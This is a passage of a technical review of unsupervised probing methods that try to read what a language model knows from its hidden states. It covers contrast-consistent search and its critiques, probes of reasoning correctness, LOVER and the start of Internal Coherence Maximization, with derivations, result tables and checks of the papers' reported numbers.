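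The two hidden states differ most obviously because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the method subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, a step called normalisation. The normalised states should still contain information about whether "Yes" is the right answer to this particular question.

The probe then turns each normalised hidden state $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a probability that the text is true:

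$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction to be learned, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the $\theta$ and $b$ that make the sum of two losses as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

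If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency loss is 0.01, because the two probabilities add up to 1.1 instead of 1. The confidence loss is 0.04.

Each loss rules out a useless solution that the other allows. A probe trained only on the consistency loss could give 0.5 to every text, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't favor either answer. The confidence loss for that probe is 0.25 per question. If only the confidence loss were used, the probe could give 0 to every text, which would have a consistency loss of 1 per question.

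To answer a question, the method averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which gives 0.85 in the example, and answers "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. However, the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so a probe that separates the answers perfectly may have every one reversed. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy. This uses one small piece of information from the correct answers, although they also describe a way to avoid using it.

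### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all much less capable than current ones, on ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive, choosing the more plausible ending of a story, and answering questions about a passage. Every task had two options, each correct equally often, so guessing would score 50%. The averages below leave out one model, T0, because its training included nine of the ten datasets.

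| Method | Accuracy (%) | Spread across prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Own answers, adjusted so that each option comes up equally often | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Probe trained with correct answers | 83.7 | 2.4 |

Contrast-consistent search beat the adjusted answers by 4 points on average, with a gain of nearly 13 points for T5 and a loss of 2 points for RoBERTa. A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others. One trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the others, so the probe was probably not just learning some quirk of each dataset.

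Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to try to mislead the model. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's hidden states therefore seemed to hold more accurate information than its answers showed. But the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than the wrong answers, since correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model.

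The method in the third row of the table subtracts one hidden state of each pair from the other and finds the direction in which these differences vary most (the top principal component). Although it uses no rule about probabilities, it came within about a point of contrast-consistent search.

### Any yes-or-no feature has zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can obey the rule about negations. Burns and colleagues had argued that truth obeys this rule and that few other features in a model are likely to.

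Take any feature $h(q)$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Then

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\right]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

The second line is zero because one of $h(q)$ and $1 - h(q)$ is always 0. The probe's averaged answer is $h(q)$, so it is "Yes" for exactly the questions with an even number of letters. No probe can have a lower loss than this one.

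A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ for both texts of a question turns a pair with 0.9 and 0.2 into one with 0.1 and 0.8. The answer flips from "Yes" to "No", but the probabilities still miss a total of 1 by 0.1, so the consistency loss stays the same. The original confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so Farquhar and colleagues corrected it. Their version squares the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1-p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, which gives 0.01 for both pairs. Because the replacement can be made for any set of questions, a probe that is right about every question can have the same loss as one that is wrong about half of them. The Canberra and Sydney example had the same problem, but there the model's stated beliefs could break the tie.

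Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe can learn a feature only if the hidden states encode it linearly, and they may well not encode whether a question has an even number of letters. So the theorems refute the argument that a low loss shows a probe has found truth, but only experiments can show which features a probe learns in practice.

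### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues began with film reviews, using DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Each pair consisted of a review labelled "positive" and the same review labelled "negative". They added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half, then trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values. The probes distinguished positive from negative reviews well without the extra words, but accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added, and many probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

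A probe that compares two texts can learn a word even when it appears in both. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest that this happens because a model may represent a combination of two features along a separate direction. Suppose one direction separates "positive, Banana" and "negative, Shed" from "negative, Banana" and "positive, Shed". The two texts in every pair then get opposite scores, and which text scores higher depends only on the added word.

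The next experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and added at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the opinion and the label were the same word, so the result doesn't prove that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

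In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but gave no opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the probes answered as Alice would on texts about companies, while still doing well on other topics. This result is less robust than the others. It did not appear in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models. The explicit opinion also had little effect with T5-FLAN-XXL unless the prompt repeated it several times.

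Real datasets can also contain distractions that nobody put there on purpose. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found one in COPA, a set of questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. They reformulated the search so that it returns a ranked list of directions instead of a single one. With Llama-2-7b, the top direction tracked whether an option was pleasant or unpleasant. For example, after "The host served dinner to his guests", the option about hungry guests scored 3.2 and the one about gracious guests scored −2.3. The top direction picked the right option only slightly more often than chance, while the second direction reached 70% accuracy.

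Schouten and Bloem also tested each loss alone, on five datasets where the full method scored between 87% and 100%. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. Training with only the confidence loss did not produce the useless solution with 0 for every text, presumably because the hidden states were centred on zero and these probes had no constant $b$ to shift the scores.

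The confidence loss does more than prevent outputs of 0.5, since accuracy stayed low when Schouten and Bloem prevented them in other ways. If hidden states hardly vary along a direction, a probe using that direction gives every text a probability close to 0.5, so the two probabilities in a pair add up to about 1 whatever the texts mean. The confidence loss steers the probe towards directions with a lot of variation. In simple datasets of true and false statements, truth is often one of the things that vary most between the two texts of a pair, so the method works, and the confidence loss contributes more to this success than the loss that encodes the rule about negations.

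### Removing the distractions

If another feature stands out more than truth, one remedy is to remove that feature before training. Laurito and colleagues average the two hidden states of each pair and cluster the averages. Each pair contains one true and one false text, so truth should cancel out in the average, while a word that appears in both texts remains. The clusters should therefore separate the "Banana" pairs from the "Shed" pairs, but not right answers from wrong ones. The method then normalises the "Yes" and "No" states separately within each cluster, which removes the differences caused by the word.

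Laurito and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, with these average accuracies in per cent. "Top direction" is the principal-component method.

| Test | Contrast-consistent search | With clusters | Top direction | With clusters | Trained with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Factual claims, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
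| Factual claims, professor prompt | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Clustering closed more than half of the accuracy gap between contrast-consistent search and the probe trained with answers. Laurito and colleagues also found that distractions generally affected the original method less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. For example, few of the Mistral probes tracked Alice's opinion, although most no longer tracked the sentiment either.

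Clustering didn't help with the factual claims. The prompts for these claims differed only in their instructions. The professor prompt introduced a Professor Smith, who researches every claim and doesn't fall for myths, and it raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search by 10 points. These prompts contain no distracting word to remove, and Laurito and colleagues say that their method can't separate what a model knows from what it attributes to a character it is simulating.

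Telling a model's own knowledge apart from the beliefs of people it simulates may be the harder problem. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet. Those beliefs satisfy the rule about negations as well as the model's own knowledge does, and they often satisfy other logical rules too. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that adding more rules would eliminate silly features like "Banana" but not the beliefs of simulated people.

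Researchers still build on the idea. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) starts from the same pairs of texts to measure how robust a model's latent knowledge is, and LOVER adds rules to extend the method to whole solutions.

### Probes trained with correct answers

Hidden states seem to carry information about whether a model's reasoning is correct. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six open reasoning models, which often reach an answer, write something like "wait", and then try again. They split each chain of thought at such words, so that every piece contained one intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each of these answers with the known solution and labelled it right or wrong. The researchers then trained a small probe to predict the label from the last layer's hidden state at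 the end of the piece.

They measured the probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on the competition problems in MATH, and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was above 0.9 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, although that test covered only 25 problems.

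The probes were also fairly well calibrated. Their calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, was 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and never above 0.14. Both measures got worse when Zhang and colleagues moved the Llama probe from GSM8K to other kinds of problem. It still did well on MATH, but on AIME its AUC was 0.69 and its calibration error 0.25, and on the logic puzzles its AUC was only 0.56.

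Zhang and colleagues tested the probe by stopping the Llama model as soon as an intermediate answer got a probability above 0.85. On MATH, this saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a slightly lower threshold, accuracy was 87.4%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers used a similar number of tokens to that lower threshold, but accuracy was only about 82.5%.

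The results are less clearly useful for choosing between candidate solutions. The AUC pools answers to many problems, so a probe could score well partly by detecting which problems are easy. That would help someone decide when to stop, but it wouldn't help them tell which of two solutions to the same problem is right.

They also don't show that contrast-consistent search would find the same signal. Consistency alone doesn't specify which of the many directions in the hidden states to use, as labels do. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, with T5-11B on a topic-classification task, a probe trained with correct answers solved the task, while all the methods without labels performed close to chance. The hidden states contained the information, but it didn't stand out enough for those methods to find it. On the factual claims that Laurito and colleagues tested, the probe trained with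 answers also did better, scoring 81% under both prompts, while contrast-consistent search went from 66% to 76%.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that better monitoring of hidden states was increasingly urgent for Anthropic because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

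## LOVER, which scores whole solutions by three logical rules

Contrast-consistent search works only on yes-or-no questions, because it needs one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any question with a definite answer. Its method, LOVER, makes two copies of a solution the model has written and adds "This is a true answer" to the end of one and "This is a false answer" to the end of the other. Exactly one of these statements is true.

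LOVER's other two rules apply across several solutions to the same question. Solutions with the same final answer are either all right or all wrong, and only one of the final answers can be right. LOVER trains a small network to score solutions in a way that obeys all three rules, without any correct answers to learn from.

Each variable in LOVER stands for a whole solution. LOVER never checks intermediate claims, so a solution counts as true if its final answer is right, even if it contains two mistakes that cancel each other out.

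### From ten solutions to one answer

LOVER starts with ten solutions. To make them differ, Wang and colleagues take the model's ten most likely first tokens and let the model continue from each, always choosing the most likely next token. Some of these solutions contain a chain of thought even if the prompt doesn't ask for one.

The language model then reads each solution twice, once with each ending. Each time, LOVER records the hidden state at the last token in a middle layer, and a small network with two hidden layers turns it into a probability that the text is true. Let $p_i^+$ be this probability for solution $i$ with the "true" ending, and $p_i^-$ the one with the "false" ending. As in contrast-consistent search, the solution's score is the average of $p_i^+$ and $1 - p_i^-$:

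$$s_i = \frac{1}{2}\left[p_i^+ + (1 - p_i^-)\right]$$

Finally, LOVER groups the solutions by final answer and combines the scores within each group. LOVER (sum) adds the scores, and LOVER (max) takes the highest. Suppose four solutions have the answers 18, 18, 24 and 30, with scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. The answer 18 then gets 1.1 under LOVER (sum) and 0.6 under LOVER (max), while 24 gets 0.9 and 30 gets 0.2 under both.

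| Answer | Scores | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.6, 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 24 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Summing the scores picks 18, and taking the maximum picks 24. LOVER (sum) is a vote weighted by each solution's score, so the number of solutions behind an answer still matters a lot. An answer with two solutions beats one with three only if its average score is more than one and a half times as high.

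### The three losses

Training makes the sum of three losses as small as possible over a large set of questions. For the negation rule, LOVER reuses the two losses of contrast-consistent search and adds them up over the $N$ solutions to a question:

$$L_{\text{negation}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[p_i^+ + p_i^- - 1\right]^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\{p_i^+, p_i^-\}^2$$

The same-answer rule penalises differences between solutions that agree. If $A_k$ is the group of solutions with the $k$-th answer, the loss is

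$$L_{\text{same}} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \sum_{i,j \in A_k} \left( \left[p_i^+ - p_j^+\right]^2 + \left[p_i^- - p_j^-\right]^2 \right)$$

where $M$ is the number of different answers. For the exactly-one rule, LOVER draws one solution at random from each group. If $q_k$ is the value of $p^+$ for the solution from group $k$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{one}} = \left[\sum_{k=1}^{M} q_k - 1\right]^2 + H\left(\frac{q_1}{\sum_k q_k}, \ldots, \frac{q_M}{\sum_k q_k}\right)$$

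Here $H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and $\ln M$ when all the answers have equal probability. Wang and colleagues added this term because the network otherwise tended to give every answer about the same probability. For example, it could give three answers probabilities of 1/3 each, which add up to 1 but don't favour any answer.

In the example with 18, 24 and 30, suppose each $p_i^-$ equals $1 - p_i^+$, so each score equals $p_i^+$. The negation loss is 0.46, and more than half of it comes from the solution with a score of 0.5. The same-answer loss is 0.04, since the two solutions that answer 18 have similar scores. If LOVER draws the one that scores 0.6, the three probabilities add up to 1.7, and the exactly-one loss is 0.49 plus an entropy of 0.96. The three losses total about 1.95. Training could reduce this total to zero by marking both solutions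 that answer 18 true and the other two false.

### Any single answer can have zero loss

Marking only 24 true would also bring the loss to zero, and so would marking only 30 true. In general, choose any answer group, right or wrong. Set $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for every solution in it, and $p^+ = 0$ and $p^- = 1$ for all the others. Then

$$L_{\text{negation}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 + 0 - 1)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\{1, 0\}^2 = 0$$

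$$L_{\text{same}} = 0, \text{ because all the solutions in a group have equal values}$$

$$L_{\text{one}} = (1 + 0 + \cdots + 0 - 1)^2 + H(1, 0, \ldots, 0) = 0$$

No loss can be negative, so this is the minimum. A real network never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but its loss can get arbitrarily close to zero for any choice of group. The rules alone therefore can't determine the right answer.

In the example, the rules exclude all but three of the 16 ways to mark four solutions true or false. But the remaining choices multiply across questions. A hundred questions with three answers each have $3^{100}$ zero-loss labellings, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, and at most one of them is right about every question.

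LOVER still has two advantages over contrast-consistent search. First, it penalizes features that depend only on the question, whereas in contrast-consistent search every yes-or-no feature of the questions can have zero loss. A feature such as whether the question has an even number of letters is the same for all solutions to that question. If the solutions give three different answers, the three probabilities add up to 3 or 0 instead of 1, and the loss is high. Second, the exactly-one rule can determine which end of the scale means "true". If the network swaps true and false on a question with three answers, it marks two answers true instead of one, which adds 1 plus an entropy of 0.69 to the loss. On a question with two answers, the swap does not change the loss.

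The rules can't exclude a feature that separates the answers to the same question. For example, a network could recognise the answer a careless student would give. It would give the same value to solutions with the same answer, only one answer per question would be the careless one, and the loss would be zero whenever that answer was among the samples. Farquhar and colleagues expected that extra logical rules would not solve this problem of simulated people.

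In practice, the network scores each solution separately and uses the same weights for all questions, so it can't produce an arbitrary labelling for each question. For example, it can't learn to pick the largest answer, because its input doesn't include the other answers. The labelling it learns depends on what the hidden states encode most clearly about a solution, and LOVER relies on that being correctness.

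### When all ten solutions agree

If all the solutions to a training question have the same answer, there is only one group, and the entropy is zero. The exactly-one loss becomes

$$L_{\text{one}} = (q_1 - 1)^2$$

The only way to bring this to zero is to call the answer true. Questions on which all the model's answers agree therefore work like labelled examples, except that the label comes from that agreement.

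When the model is good at the task, most of these labels will be right and can be useful. When all the questions are yes-or-no, the split ones have at most two answers, so swapping true and false doesn't change their loss. Only the unanimous questions then determine which end of the scale means "true".

The labels do harm when the model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, and all ten solutions conclude that it is back where it started. Training then teaches the network to give high scores to solutions with this mistake. This doesn't change the answer chosen for the original question, since all ten solutions agree. But on a similar question where only half the solutions make the mistake, the network may now prefer those. A verifier trained with correct answers would have learned from the same ten solutions to give this mistake low scores.

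Unanimous questions also don't teach the network to tell solutions apart. It can fit them perfectly without using the solution, by giving 1 to every text that ends in "This is a true answer" and 0 to every text that ends in "This is a false answer". Contrast-consistent search removes this shortcut by subtracting the average hidden state for each ending. The published pseudocode for LOVER passes the hidden states to the network unchanged. On a question with three answers, the shortcut has an exactly-one loss of about 5.1, so split questions do push the network to use the solutions. But the rules don't determine which answer is right on those questions.

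How much this matters depends on how many training questions get unanimous answers and how often those answers are wrong. Wang and colleagues don't report either number.

### Accuracy compared with voting

The main tests used three small open models from 2024, all far behind current ones. On GSM8K, the network trained on 7,000 questions without their answers. The labelled verifier in the last column is the same network trained with the correct answers. These are the accuracies on the 1,319 test questions, in per cent:

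| Model | Majority voting | LOVER (max) | LOVER (sum) | Labelled verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.8 | 50.4 | 53.1 | 61.2 |
| Llama-8B | 76.0 | 70.6 | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 89.5 | 83.5 | 91.4 | 92.1 |

LOVER (sum) beats voting by 9.3 points with Mistral, 4.0 with Llama and 2.0 with Qwen, but voting also makes fewer errors with the better models. LOVER (sum) cuts those errors by 17%, 17% and 19% respectively, so it doesn't seem to get worse at correcting the vote.

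Voting leaves little to correct when most of the samples are right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, voting chose the right answer 99.7% of the time when a majority of samples were correct, but only 19.3% of the time when a minority were. As a model improves, more questions have a majority of correct samples, so voting already gets them almost all right.

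Wang and colleagues also used three other datasets. iGSM consists of artificial arithmetic problems, MMLU-Pro of exam questions with ten options, and HotpotQA of questions that require combining facts, here limited to those with a yes-or-no answer. The gains over voting were, in points:

| Model | GSM8K | iGSM | HotpotQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.3 | 6.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Llama-8B | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
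| Qwen-7B | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 4.2 |

The gain shrinks steadily only on the two mathematical datasets. On MMLU-Pro, the weakest model benefited least.

The table also contradicts the paper's claim that LOVER (sum) has the highest accuracy in all scenarios. With Qwen-7B on HotpotQA, voting scored 83.41% and LOVER 82.75%. The difference is only three questions out of 458, which is weak evidence that voting is better there, but many of the other gaps are also small. For example, Qwen's gain on iGSM is four questions out of 400.

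Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, voting scored 60.3%, LOVER (sum) 63.6% and the labelled verifier 65.6%. According to the paper's abstract, LOVER reaches 95% of the labelled verifier's level. From the averages in the table, the figure is about 97%, but voting alone reaches 92%, so the improvement over voting is more informative. LOVER closes about three fifths of the gap between voting and the labelled verifier, which is still a good result for a method that needs no labels.

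LOVER (max) averaged 59.1%, slightly less than voting. If the network had reached zero loss on the test questions, both versions of LOVER would always choose the same answer, because one answer would have scores of 1 and all the others scores of 0. For Qwen on GSM8K, their accuracies differ by 8 points, so they chose different answers on at least 105 of the 1,319 questions. The network's scores evidently violate the rules quite often, and LOVER (sum) does well partly because it still counts votes.

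Voting may also be a weaker baseline than usual in these tests. When the models wrote the most likely token at each step, they scored only 16.2%, 36.1% and 61.7% on GSM8K, which suggests that they often answered without reasoning first. Prompting them for a chain of thought would probably make voting more accurate, and might leave less room for LOVER to improve on it.

### Removing rules and changing layers

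Wang and colleagues trained versions of LOVER for Mistral-7B, each with one loss removed, to see what each rule contributes. Majority voting scored 43.8% on GSM8K and 41.1% on MMLU-Pro.

| Version | GSM8K (sum) | GSM8K (max) | MMLU-Pro (sum) | MMLU-Pro (max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 53.1 | 50.4 | 41.8 | 40.4 |
| Without the negation rule | 51.8 | 34.8 | 40.1 | 37.4 |
| Without the same-answer rule | 52.8 | 44.2 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
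| Without the exactly-one rule | 50.0 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 35.4 |

For LOVER (sum), the exactly-one rule matters most. Wang and colleagues explain that without it, the network tends to give 1 to every text with the "true" ending and 0 to every text with the "false" ending. This explanation is incomplete, because if every solution had the same score, LOVER (sum) would be identical to majority voting and score 43.8% on GSM8K. It scored 50.0% without the rule, so about two thirds of its gain over voting doesn't depend on the rule. On MMLU-Pro, however, removing the rule made LOVER do worse than voting.

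When the scores of solutions with the same answer were summed, removing the same-answer rule lowered accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.4 points, or five questions. Summing already pools these solutions, so there is less need to make their scores equal. The rule matters more when only the highest score for each answer counts, because a single solution with too high a score can decide the result. Wang and colleagues add that the rule has a drawback, since two solutions can reach the same answer even if one contains a reasoning error.

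Another version of the exactly-one loss expresses the rule as a logical formula, with probabilities in place of truth values. It scored 53.0% with sums, almost the same as the standard version, and 46.4% with the maximum.

The choice of layer made little difference with sums. On GSM8K, accuracy ranged from 51.8% at layer 5 of Mistral's 32 to 53.1% at layer 20. With the maximum, accuracy was 50.4% at layer 20 but at most 38.8% at the other four layers tested, well below voting. Anyone using LOVER (max) therefore needs some questions with known answers to find a good layer.

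The result for layer 5 is a bit suspicious, because probes trained to recognise true statements usually do best in the middle layers. LOVER (sum) got 86% of its gain over voting from this early layer, where hidden states are still close to the individual words. The network may therefore be responding partly to the form of a solution, such as whether it shows its working. That would help here, because some of the ten solutions contain reasoning and others probably don't.

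The experiments with other ways of producing solutions, including CoT-Decoding, are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. CoT-Decoding is an earlier method that uses no labels. It weights each solution by how much more probability the model gave to the tokens of the solution's final answer than to the runner-up tokens.

| How Mistral-7B produced its solutions | Majority voting | CoT-Decoding | LOVER (sum) |
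|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different first tokens | 43.8 | 47.8 | 53.1 |
| Random sampling | 27.1 | 28.1 | 31.3 |
| Beam search | 24.8 | 24.9 | 28.2 |

Beam search keeps the continuations that are most likely overall. LOVER beat voting by 9.3 points when the solutions started from ten different first tokens, by 4.2 with random sampling, and by 3.4 with beam search. Switching from random sampling to ten different first tokens improved voting by nearly 17 points, much more than LOVER added in any of the three cases.

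### Six unseen tasks

Wang and colleagues then tested LOVER for Mistral-7B on six tasks it had not trained on, from a collection of difficult problems called BIG-Bench Hard.

| Task | Majority voting | CoT-Decoding | LOVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies | 25.6 | 39.6 | 44.8 |
| Causal judgement | 45.9 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Boolean expressions | 61.6 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| Navigate | 49.6 | 57.2 | 57.6 |
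| Object counting | 46.0 | 48.0 | 48.4 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.4 |
| Average | 40.1 | 48.2 | 49.3 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 2.5% over voting, but LOVER's scores in the table average 9.2 points above voting and 1.1 above CoT-Decoding. The lead over CoT-Decoding is about 17 questions out of 1,437, 13 of them from Web of Lies, so these tasks provide little evidence that the logical rules add anything to a simple measure of confidence.

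In Web of Lies, the model must decide whether a certain person tells the truth, given who accuses whom of lying. The answer is yes or no, so guessing would get about 50%, but voting got 25.6% and LOVER 44.8%. Only exact matches counted as correct, so a likely reason for the low scores is that many solutions didn't contain an answer in the expected form. If so, some of LOVER's lead over voting may come from choosing solutions that end in a usable answer.

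### What hidden states can add

Since the rules accept any single answer, LOVER has to rely on hidden states to find the right one. Experiments with probes trained on labelled answers show that hidden states can help. Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had Mistral-7B answer trivia questions 30 times each, then used such a probe to choose one answer per question. When they asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe chose Blaenavon, which is correct.

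Overall, the probe scored 71% and voting scored 67%. On questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but got it right at least once, the probe scored 53% and voting scored 0%. Where the model was mostly right, the probe scored 89% and voting scored 99%, so the probe sometimes overruled a correct vote and chose a wrong answer.

LOVER (sum) is less likely to overrule the majority. Even if the Blaenavon solution scored 1, LOVER (sum) would pick Blaenavon only if the 29 Caerleon solutions had an average score below about 0.034. This helps when the majority is correct, but it also means LOVER (sum) will rarely pick a correct answer that appears only once.

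Some probes detect little more than which problems are easy. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), Bulut tested a probe that read the first four tokens of each solution from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its AUC was 0.85 across many problems but 0.50, no better than guessing, among solutions to the same problem. LOVER's exactly-one rule gives some protection against this. A network that detected only difficulty would give every solution to a question the same score, which the entropy term penalises. LOVER also reads finished solutions, which should contain more information than the first four tokens.

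Some evidence suggests that hidden states can distinguish between solutions to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of solutions to logic puzzles. Given a right and a wrong solution to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, although the test had only 73 pairs. A language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, so the visible words also contained much of the information. The probe did not measurably improve decisions about when to withhold an answer once those decisions took into account how much several finished solutions agreed.

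Labels make the information in hidden states easier to use. *CLUE* (2025) presents a later verifier that measures how the hidden state changes from the start of the reasoning to the end, then compares this change with those from past solutions labeled right or wrong. Its gains over confidence-based methods were clearest for smaller and less well-calibrated models.

### When no sampled answer is right

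The exactly-one rule assumes that one of the sampled answers is right. If none is, the correct labelling marks every solution false, which has a loss of at least 1, and every labelling with zero loss marks a wrong answer true. Training on such a question therefore pushes the network towards marking a wrong answer true. At test time, LOVER still returns the highest-scoring answer, because it has no way to reject them all.

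Changing the rule to "at most one answer is right" would let the network reject every solution to a question, but a network that rejected every solution to every question would also satisfy the rule.

To justify the assumption, Wang and colleagues report a pass@10 of 91.43% for Qwen-2.5 on GSM8K. But their labelled verifier scored 92.11% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, which is nine more questions correct. The two figures can't both be right for the same samples, because a verifier can't choose a correct answer that wasn't sampled. The 91.43% may be a copying mistake, since LOVER (sum) has exactly that accuracy with the same model. If so, the true pass@10 is at least 92.11%, and the assumption holds slightly more often on GSM8K than the paper claims.

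The assumption is less safe for weaker models and harder problems. For Mistral on GSM8K, the labelled verifier's accuracy shows only that at least 61.2% of the test questions had a right answer among the samples. On iGSM, Wang and colleagues tested Mistral on problems of increasing difficulty, with 100 questions per level. LOVER's gain over voting was 12 points on problems with up to 2 operations, then fell to 7, 5 and finally 3 points as the limit rose to 16 operations. Wang and colleagues call the gains stable because they measure them relative to voting's accuracy, which also fell, from 55% to 18%. As a share of voting's errors, the gain fell from 27% to 4%. One likely reason is that fewer of the harder questions had a right answer among the samples.

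Drawing more samples doesn't always solve this. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had three open models answer about 1,700 factual questions 1,000 times each. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Voting got 22.0% of the questions right and a labelled probe 23.7%, while a perfect selector would have got 44.3%. The researchers then added the right answer by hand wherever the model had never produced it. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, and its accuracy rose to 32.0%. For those questions, the hidden states contained enough information to recognise the right answer, but no verifier could have chosen it from the samples because the models had never written it.

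## Internal Coherence Maximization, which labels many solutions at once

LOVER's rules only link solutions to the same question, while Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) also links solutions to different questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICM as a way to train a model on labels it produced itself. ICM labels every solution in a large collection "True" or "False" and looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others.

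Suppose a pretrained model (one trained only to predict text) gets a prompt containing a hundred maths solutions, with the correct ones labelled "True" and the others "False". It can predict the label of another solution fairly well if it recognises what the solutions with the same label have in common. Random labels would give it no pattern to recognise. ICM relies on correctness being a pattern the model has already learned.

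### Mutual predictability and contradictions

Let $D$ be a set of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Its mutual predictability is

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i))$$

Each term is the log of the probability that the model gives to one label when the prompt contains all the other examples with their labels. A label the model is certain of adds 0, and one it considers a coin toss adds −0.69. If $\mathcal{I}(D)$ is the number of contradictions among the labels, ICM tries to maximise

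$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Wen and colleagues started with 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels.

One of their main tests was judging candidate solutions to GSM8K problems. The paper gives the rule for this task as "two different answers cannot both be true". *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a 2026 follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, adds that solutions with the same answer must get the same label. These rules are close to LOVER's, but ICM can mark every solution to a question false. As in LOVER, the same-answer rule ignores errors in the steps. The answer key here takes those errors into account, so the rule sometimes forbids the correct labels.

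### The search and the repair step

The GSM8K training set had 2,560 solutions, far too many to try every combination of labels. ICM searches step by step instead:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example, preferably one that shares a question with a labelled one, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others. The search can also return to an example it has already labelled.
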